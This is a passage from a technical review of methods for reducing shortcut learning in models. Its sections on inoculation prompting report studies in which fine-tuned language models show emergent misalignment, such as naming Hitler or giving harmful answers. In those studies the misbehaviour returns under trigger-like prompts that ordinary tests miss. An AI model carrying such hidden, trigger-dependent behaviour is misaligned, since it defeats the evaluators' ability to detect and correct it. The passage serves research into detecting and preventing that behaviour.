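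In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, models said their name was Hitler in 31% of test answers when the question asked for that format. The inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. The table shows those nine models' results under different test prompts, again with the unusual format.

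| Prompt at test time | Answers that named Hitler |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none |
| The inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |
| "Never adopt any unexpected characters" | A substantial share |

The last result is hard to explain if the models were following the prompt's meaning. In training, certain words always accompanied the unwanted answers, and nothing taught the models that the opposite instruction should have the opposite effect. The remedy had created a new shortcut in which the prompt's wording was the cue. The problem was less severe with a different inoculation prompt, because the behaviour returned only under prompts very close to that one.

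Other remedies can hide behaviour in the same way. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the model was asked to answer in a code template.

Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. One experiment trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia only. Under that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers used in training, and about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The formula would predict an improvement, because the prompt already leads the model to write answers like the ones it wrote for training, so training has less to change.

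The other change was to include written reasoning in the training answers. Under a similar prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after ordinary training on another model's answers. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning, which often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. It was 6.3% when the reasoning was deleted but its empty tags remained, so the format may account for part of the improvement.

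These changes could help explain why inoculation has worked better in practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, where the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train Claude. But the tests behind the reported reduction did not include the inoculation prompt, so they could have missed behaviour that depends on it.

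### Predicting which prompts will bring a behaviour back

A tester cannot try every prompt, and cannot reliably identify the risky ones by how similar their wording is to the inoculation prompt. For example, "You write secure code" can bring back the bad behaviour of a model inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer each test prompt, then measured how close that state was to the average state over the inoculated training examples. For comparison, they used a separate language model to measure how similar each test prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt.

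The experiments tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on two behaviours: emergent misalignment after training on bad advice, and writing in capital letters after training on answers that were both capitalised and in a foreign language. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how often a prompt brought the behaviour back.

| Behaviour and model size | Similarity of internal states | Similarity of text |
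|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed for capital letters because instructions to use capitals and instructions to avoid them share most of their words. Internal similarity could help a tester choose which prompts to examine first, but only if the tester has a list of candidate prompts and access to the model's internal states. The results also do not show that the similar state causes the behaviour. To test that, an experiment would have to alter the state directly and check whether the answers changed.

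### Inoculation without a prompt

If the wording of the prompt becomes a cue, a designer can try to produce the unwanted behaviour without a prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, do this with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a designer can attach to a model and remove later:

1. They train one adapter on examples of only the unwanted behaviour. These can come from a different source than the main training data.
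2. They attach that adapter, freeze it, and train a second adapter on data that contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour.
3. They discard the first adapter and keep the second.

The frozen adapter plays much the same role as the bias-only model in product of experts. Both supply the unwanted pattern during training, so the part the designer keeps is under less pressure to learn it. A frozen adapter with random weights did not help, so the benefit depends on what the adapter has learned.

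Adapters can also suppress behaviour that no prompt can produce. In one test, the training answers were in French and written in a cipher the model did not know. The aim was to teach the model to answer in French without teaching it the cipher. An inoculation prompt failed because the model could not use the cipher on request, but all three versions of the adapter method succeeded.

Riché and colleagues found that the plain version of the adapter method added no surprising triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompts had left them. They searched with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. An automated search also found no prompts that made the model worse than it had been before training, though they call this weak evidence.

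The plain version kept less of the wanted behaviour than prompting did, on average over nine experiments. Two variants that let the model adjust the adapters' strength during training kept more of the wanted behaviour, but they suppressed less of the unwanted behaviour and left some triggers, though these were weaker than the ones prompting left. The margins of error on the averages are wide, so it is uncertain how much better adapters are overall, but the evidence that they leave fewer triggers is stronger.

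### A new word for the training context

Existing words have meanings and associations that other prompts can share. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, therefore gave a model a new token whose meaning they could control. Before the usual fine-tuning, the model read about 300 million tokens of documents that used the new token to name a quarantine mode, in which AI systems may behave unsafely. They then trained it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a prompt saying that it was in this mode.

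When tested without that prompt, the model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompt but without the documents or the new token. On tests of broader misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests.

The new token did not prevent conditional misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues tried prompts without the token that placed the assistant in some other mode:

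| Prompt at test time | Risky advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

An ordinary English phrase undid nearly all the benefit. All three prompts say that the assistant is in some mode, so the model may have responded partly to the sentence pattern rather than the meaning of "quarantine". The method also worked poorly on a smaller model and gave mixed results on a larger one. Using six times as many documents made the results worse, possibly because the model learned more about the unsafe behaviour than about the condition attached to it.

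### Consistency training after inoculation

Another option is to keep the inoculation prompt and then train the model not to react to it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) start with an inoculated model and collect its answers to ordinary prompts. They then put the inoculation prompt back and train the model to give the same answers. Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt fell to near zero on average across three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Reworded and indirect versions of the prompt also produced fewer misaligned answers.

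Inoculation makes the model's ordinary answers good before consistency training copies them, so the training is less likely to entrench a fault. The designer also knows at least one trigger, the inoculation prompt.

The measurements are fairly coarse because each version of a model answered only eight questions, five times each. Even if all 40 answers were good, the true rate of bad answers could be as high as about 7%. Pooling results across models makes the average more precise but could hide a weakness in one of them. The result is still promising because the method worked on reworded prompts as well as on the one used in training.

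### Describing how the labels were made

Inoculation prompts describe the unwanted behaviour, whereas the training prompts in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describe how reliable or biased the evaluator judging the answers is. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The reward depended on a number s between 0.5 and 1.5, which represented how much the evaluator liked agreement:

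| User's answer | Reward for agreeing | Reward for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

Agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than correcting it when s is 1.5, and less when s is 0.5. If s is spread evenly over its range, the two options earn the same on average, so a model that does not know s gains nothing by checking the sum. Harris and colleagues included s in the prompt, which lets the model learn when correcting the answer earns more. They then tested the model with s set to 0, lower than any value in training.

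On average, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the label and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to use the label well, but in the other three it hardly improved. Unlike the restaurant data, this training set included cases where the reward favoured the intended behaviour, so the model had some direct evidence of what a strict evaluator wants.

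A second experiment had no such cases. Every training article had either a progressive or a conservative slant, which was labeled in the prompt. When the test prompt asked for an unbiased article, 64.8% of the model's responses to paired political questions were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training on the same articles. The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the label prevented only about half of the decline. Harris and colleagues did not compare their method with inoculation prompting.

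### Editing the input at test time

A user who can't retrain a model can still change its input. Matton and colleagues propose making one version of the input for each value of the shortcut, running the model on every version, and averaging its predictions. For biographies with gender as the shortcut, one version describes a man and the other a woman, with the same career details. The averaged prediction no longer depends on the person's actual gender, as long as the weights in the average don't depend on it either. The edits resemble counterfactual training examples, except that they change the shortcut and leave the label alone.

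The prediction is

combined prediction = sum over shortcut values of (weight × model's prediction with that value)

Matton and colleagues prove that weighting each value of the shortcut by its probability in the training data, given the relevant content of the text, gives the best possible prediction that does not depend on the shortcut. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training probabilities correctly, that the edits change only the shortcut, and that the relevant content and the shortcut are independent once the label is known.

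Suppose that 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. Suppose also that a person's career details alone give an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that the person is an attorney. Describing the person as a man multiplies those odds by 19, because men are 19 times as common among attorneys as among paralegals, and describing the person as a woman divides them by 19.

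| Version of the biography | Model's probability of "attorney" | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.987 | 0.77 |
| Woman | 0.174 | 0.23 |

The weight for the woman's version is the proportion of people with these career details in the training data who are women, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. The weighted average is 0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.174 ≈ 0.80, which is exactly the probability based on the career details alone. Equal weights would give 0.58.

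A user who has only the trained model and some unlabelled biographies generally cannot work out these weights. If half the paralegals but only 0.28% of the attorneys in a different training set were women, a model trained on it could make the same two predictions, 0.987 and 0.174, for a person whose career details alone give a 97% chance of being an attorney. The best weight for the woman's version would then be less than 0.02. The user can tell from the two predictions how strongly gender affects the model, but not what probability the career details alone would give. Counting men and women in the new biographies does not help, because the link between gender and occupation may have changed since training.

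Fixed weights, such as an equal split, avoid the problem, but the resulting probabilities may be wrong. Under the same assumptions, any fixed weights still rank people in the right order, because changing the gender shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every biography. Fixed weights are therefore enough for picking out the most likely attorneys, but not for decisions that depend on the exact probability.

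The best weights can also be estimated from the probability that the language model assigns to the text of each version. This works if those probabilities match the training data and the edited versions are equally natural apart from the shortcut. Matton and colleagues use three checks on unlabelled data to decide whether to trust these estimates or use equal weights.

They tested this on biographies and on maths solutions followed by a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". Gender or opinion matched the label in most training examples, and this relationship was reversed in the test. The table gives the same kind of ranking score as for the chest X-rays, where 0.5 is chance. In training, some models learned to predict all the text and others only the label.

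| Method | Maths, all text | Biographies, all text | Maths, label only | Biographies, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Estimated weights | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Automatic choice | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| No edits, trained on balanced data | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Even equal weights came close to retraining on balanced data in three of the four cases. The estimated weights did better when the models had learned to predict all the text, which is consistent with the theory, and worse when they had learned to predict only the label. Averaging also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. With equal weights, their scores rose from 0.11 to 0.61 on maths and from 0.76 to 0.79 on biographies.

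The user has to know the shortcut and run the model on every version of the input. The method also requires that an editor can change the shortcut without changing the core feature. Replacing an opinion is easy, and a language model can usually change the gender in a biography. Changing the word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis requires rewording one of them, which could also change whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

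## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

The choice of remedy depends mainly on whether the designer can retrain the model, whether anyone knows what the shortcut is, whether the training data contain counterexamples to it, and whether people or a program can annotate the core feature. These answers suggest what to try first, but they do not rank the remedies, because the evidence comes from separate studies of different models and tasks.

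It also matters whether the correlation will hold where the model will be used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) calls a correlation "world-induced" if it comes from the world. Such a correlation may persist after deployment, and a model that stops using it may become less accurate on typical inputs.

A designer who cannot retrain the model can still average its predictions over edited inputs, if the shortcut is known and easy to edit. Retraining only the model's last layer, on equal numbers of ordinary examples and counterexamples, is a compromise that takes little compute. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this method with four other remedies on image tasks, most of which had only eight training images in each of the smallest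 groups. Last-layer retraining was the fastest, but its gains were mostly modest. The networks had usually memorised the images already, which left almost no loss to correct, so the method works better with examples the model has not trained on.

A designer who knows the shortcut has the most options, because they can write counterexamples, build a bias-only model or describe the shortcut in an inoculation prompt. If the shortcut is unknown, an audit should come first. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the model's answer. It worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness. When the shortcut was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images it put in one of the small groups belonged there, and when the shortcut was a person's gender, it found no usable groups.

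*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes an extreme case in which some combinations of label and shortcut never occur in the training data. Reweighting can't help there because there are no examples of those combinations to upweight, so the missing information has to come from new examples, a prompt or annotations of the core feature.

| Situation | What to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
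| No retraining, but the shortcut is known and easy to edit | Averaging predictions over edited inputs | Edits may also change the core feature |
| Only the last layer can be retrained | Retraining it on balanced, held-out data | Needs fresh counterexamples |
| Known shortcut, and people can write counterexamples | Adding them to the training data | The model may learn only the pattern of the additions |
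| Some counterexamples, with no way to get more | Confidence regularisation, product of experts or InterpoLL | The model may switch to another shortcut |
| Known shortcut, no counterexamples | An inoculation prompt or adapter | The behaviour may return under some prompts |
| No counterexamples, but the core feature can be annotated | An auxiliary target or notes in the input | The model may learn the feature without using it for the task |
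| Unknown shortcut, even after an audit | Longer training, related tasks or InterpoLL | All of these depend on some counterexamples |
| Text generator whose targets are too easy to predict | Targets for future tokens, or correct intermediate steps | Gains may not extend to larger problems |

### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually divide the test data into groups by label and shortcut value, such as contradictions with a negation and contradictions without one. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group, and *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, calls it the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations:

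worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups of (correct answers in the group / examples in the group)

The example below has only two groups, 900 ordinary examples and 100 counterexamples.

| | Ordinary examples | Counterexamples (worst group) | Average over all 1,000 | Average on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 96% | 40% | 90.4% | 68% |
| After the remedy | 93% | 70% | 90.7% | 81.5% |

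With the remedy, the model answers 27 fewer ordinary examples and 30 more counterexamples correctly, so its overall average hardly changes, but worst-group accuracy rises by 30 points. With 100 counterexamples, the margin of error on the 70% is about 9 points either way, so a change this large is unlikely to be chance.

Whether the remedy is worthwhile depends on the inputs the model will receive. If a share c of them are counterexamples, average accuracy changes by 30c − 3(1 − c) points, so the remedy raises it when c is above 1/11, or about 9%. Below that, the remedy lowers average accuracy, but a designer may still want it if errors on counterexamples are especially harmful.

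A remedy can change which group has the lowest accuracy. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) therefore also reports accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples, because that group is the same for every method. In one of Delzer and Bender's tests, retraining the last layer improved accuracy on the smallest group, but a much larger group became the worst one. Groups that are too broad can also hide a failure. The 70% in the example could be an average of 90% on one kind of counterexample and 50% on another.

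The accuracy on each group is more informative than the gap between them, because a remedy can close the gap by lowering the higher accuracy. A gap may also arise because the counterexamples are harder for everyone, including people. To check for this, *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) measured the same gap in people's answers to questions from SQuAD, the reading comprehension dataset. Of the seven features studied, only answer length made a considerable difference to people, so a model's gap on that feature is weak evidence of a shortcut.

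### Choosing among trained models

Training usually produces many candidate models, trained with different settings or saved at different times. Choosing the one with the best in-distribution accuracy can undo a remedy. In the example, a model that scored 97% on ordinary examples and 35% on counterexamples would average 90.8% and be chosen over the repaired model. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) reports that choosing by average accuracy on biased validation data leads to poor results on unbiased tests.

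A better method is to use worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. *Just Train Twice* (2021) needs no group labels for training, but even it uses a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings. The set must contain enough counterexamples, however. In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, the smallest groups had two validation images each. A model that gets 40% of counterexamples right has a 16% chance of getting both right. If 20 such models make independent errors, the chance that at least one scores 100% on such a group is 97%.

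Their results show the effect of such small groups. One of the remedies removes the shortcut's direction from a network's internal representation at a chosen layer. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, validation accuracy was highest when they applied this remedy at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6.

If nobody can label the groups, a trained model can help infer them. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) divides the validation set into groups inferred this way and chooses the model with the best accuracy on its worst group. This works because counterexamples are more common among high-loss examples, although wrong labels are a concern here too.

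Using the challenge set itself to choose a model causes a different problem. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examined VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images in which answers that are common for a type of question in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa. The dataset has no official validation set, so most researchers had used the test set to choose their models.

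Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the image and picked answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training for questions with the same first few words. It scored 83% on the test's yes-or-no questions, higher than any of the published methods they compared it with, but only 55% on held-out questions like those in training. A method tuned on the test set can learn the same strategy without anyone intending it.

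They also trained a model with a penalty for answering correctly when the image was replaced with a random one, and tuned the penalty's strength on the test set.

| Model | VQA-CP test | Held-out data like VQA-CP's training data | Retrained and tested on a more balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| With the penalty | 55.4% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

The penalty seems to raise out-of-distribution accuracy by almost 17 points, but the middle column shows that the same model lost more than 10 points on data like its training data. This loss looks small if in-distribution accuracy is taken from the last column, as it was in most earlier studies. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing one model, without retraining, on both kinds of data.

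### Random seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer. Accuracy on MultiNLI was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. If each method is run only once, a remedy with no effect could therefore appear to fix the shortcut or make it much worse.

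A handful of runs may still not be enough. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained ordinary BERT five times. On HANS pairs with full word overlap but no entailment, it averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. If a remedy's results varied as much, a difference of up to about 25 points between two five-run averages could easily be due to chance. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found large differences between seeds on several standard tests when fine-tuning large language models.

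### Testing beyond the targeted shortcut

A model may switch to another shortcut after a remedy, so testing only for the targeted shortcut is not enough. After inoculation, the tests should also include the inoculation prompt and variations on it, because these prompts can bring back the unwanted behaviour.

Accuracy on another dataset for the same task is useful, but it does not show whether a model has stopped using the shortcut. Mikula and colleagues used confidence regularisation to try to stop BERT from favouring answers that appear near the question's words in the passage. BERT's average F1 score on three other question-answering datasets rose by 2.8 points, and by 7.5 on one of them, but its reliance on this shortcut also rose by 1.1 points.

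They suggest that the datasets share the same shortcuts. To check this, they trained models on the other datasets and tested them on SQuAD. Every shortcut that models learned from SQuAD was also learned by a model trained on at least one of the other datasets. A model can therefore do better on new data while relying on a shortcut just as much, so a convincing evaluation needs both data from other sources and a separate test for each known shortcut.

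Settings that suit one shortcut may not suit another. Mikula and colleagues tuned two remedies on the closeness shortcut, and both worked best on that shortcut. Results on the shortcut used for tuning are therefore likely to overstate how well a remedy will work on others.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The usual measure groups answers into bins by confidence:

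expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

A model can be well calibrated and still rely entirely on a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut gives the right label on 90% of the test data, and the model always follows it with 90% confidence. Its calibration error on the test data is zero. On a challenge set where the shortcut always fails, the same model is always wrong with 90% confidence, so its calibration error is 0.9.

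In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) make the stronger claim that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models on eight text classification tasks and counted an answer as based on a shortcut if one of the three words that most influenced it was near the top of Du and colleagues' ranking for the predicted label.

The study's figures link good calibration to shortcut use on some tasks but not others. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, BERT had the most shortcut-based answers (67%) and the lowest calibration error (0.11). On classifying questions, it again had the most shortcut-based answers (97%) but by far the highest calibration error (0.39). The measure also counts words like "awesome" in a positive review as shortcuts, although they are legitimate evidence. The study gives good reason not to treat calibration as a sign of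 robustness, but only weak evidence that good calibration and shortcut use occur together.

### Shortcuts inside repaired models

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's internal representation. Mendelson and Belinkov trained probes to detect whether a premise contained all the words of its hypothesis. They measured how easily this information could be extracted using compression, which is the number of bits needed to record the answers without the model's representation divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means the information is easier to extract.

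The table shows their results for BERT on MultiNLI. The last column is accuracy on the HANS pairs with full overlap but no entailment.

| Training | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1.9 | 77.4% | Not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| Reweighting | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

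All three remedies made the model more accurate where the shortcut fails, but they also made overlap easier to extract from the model. Stronger reweighting made it easier still. Further tests covered seven combinations of three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. In all but one, negation in MultiNLI, more robust models tended to encode the shortcut more strongly. Each of these correlations is based on only six to eight models, and some are weak.

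A model can encode overlap more clearly while using it less, as in Korakakis and colleagues' tests of representations, and the HANS scores suggest that the repaired models do. They may even need the information, since a model has to detect overlap to make more cautious predictions when it occurs. Mendelson and Belinkov also note that easier extraction is not necessarily bad.

A better challenge score is not evidence that the shortcut is gone from the model's representation. Later fine-tuning on biased data might therefore lead the model to use it again, although the experiments did not test this.

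### Controls for auxiliary supervision

Four controls help to show whether an auxiliary target works because of its content, or only because it disrupts shortcut learning or comes with longer training.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, random or irrelevant targets | Whether the gain depends on what the target says about each example |
| A penalty that uses no extra information | Whether any disruption of training would help as much |
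| Equal compute and tuning for the ordinary model | Whether longer training or better settings explain the gain |
| Removing counterexamples, compared with removing random examples | Whether the target supplies new information or helps the model learn from counterexamples |

Correct explanations passed the shuffling test in experiments by Stacey and colleagues and by Ross and colleagues, but two similar methods for answering questions about images failed it. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied HINT and SCR, which train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. They replaced those parts with irrelevant or random ones and averaged accuracy on the VQA-CP test over five runs.

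| Parts of the image the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The model scored 40.1% without either method and about 8 or 9 points higher with people's annotations, but random annotations gave just as large a gain. Shrestha and colleagues then tried a penalty that used no annotations and pushed the model's scores for all answers towards zero. With this penalty applied to just 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9%.

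Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training, which helps on VQA-CP because the test reverses those frequencies. Consistent with this, HINT lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9%. They therefore recommend reporting training accuracy. A large drop is a warning sign that a method does only this, but it isn't proof, since any model that stops using a shortcut should lose some accuracy where the shortcut works.

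Intermediate text needs the same control. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained 500-million-parameter models from scratch to write out the steps of a search algorithm before giving a path through a maze. This worked much better than training on the answers alone. But models trained with each maze's steps replaced by those for a different maze did about as well, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. The swapped steps still had the format of a real search, so the format may have helped. In Frydenlund's path-star experiments, by contrast, a wrong scratchpad usually led to a wrong path, so results from one task may not apply to another.

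The ordinary model should get the same compute as the model with the remedy, including equal training time and tuning. Longer training alone can weaken a shortcut, and remedies often train for longer. Mikula and colleagues found that two remedies took about 3.5 and 4 times as long to converge as ordinary fine-tuning.

The last control is to remove the counterexamples from the training data and repeat the comparison, as Tu and colleagues did for joint training on related tasks. Both the ordinary model and the one with the auxiliary target have to train on the reduced data, since removing counterexamples may harm both. If the auxiliary target no longer helps, its earlier gain probably depended on the counterexamples.
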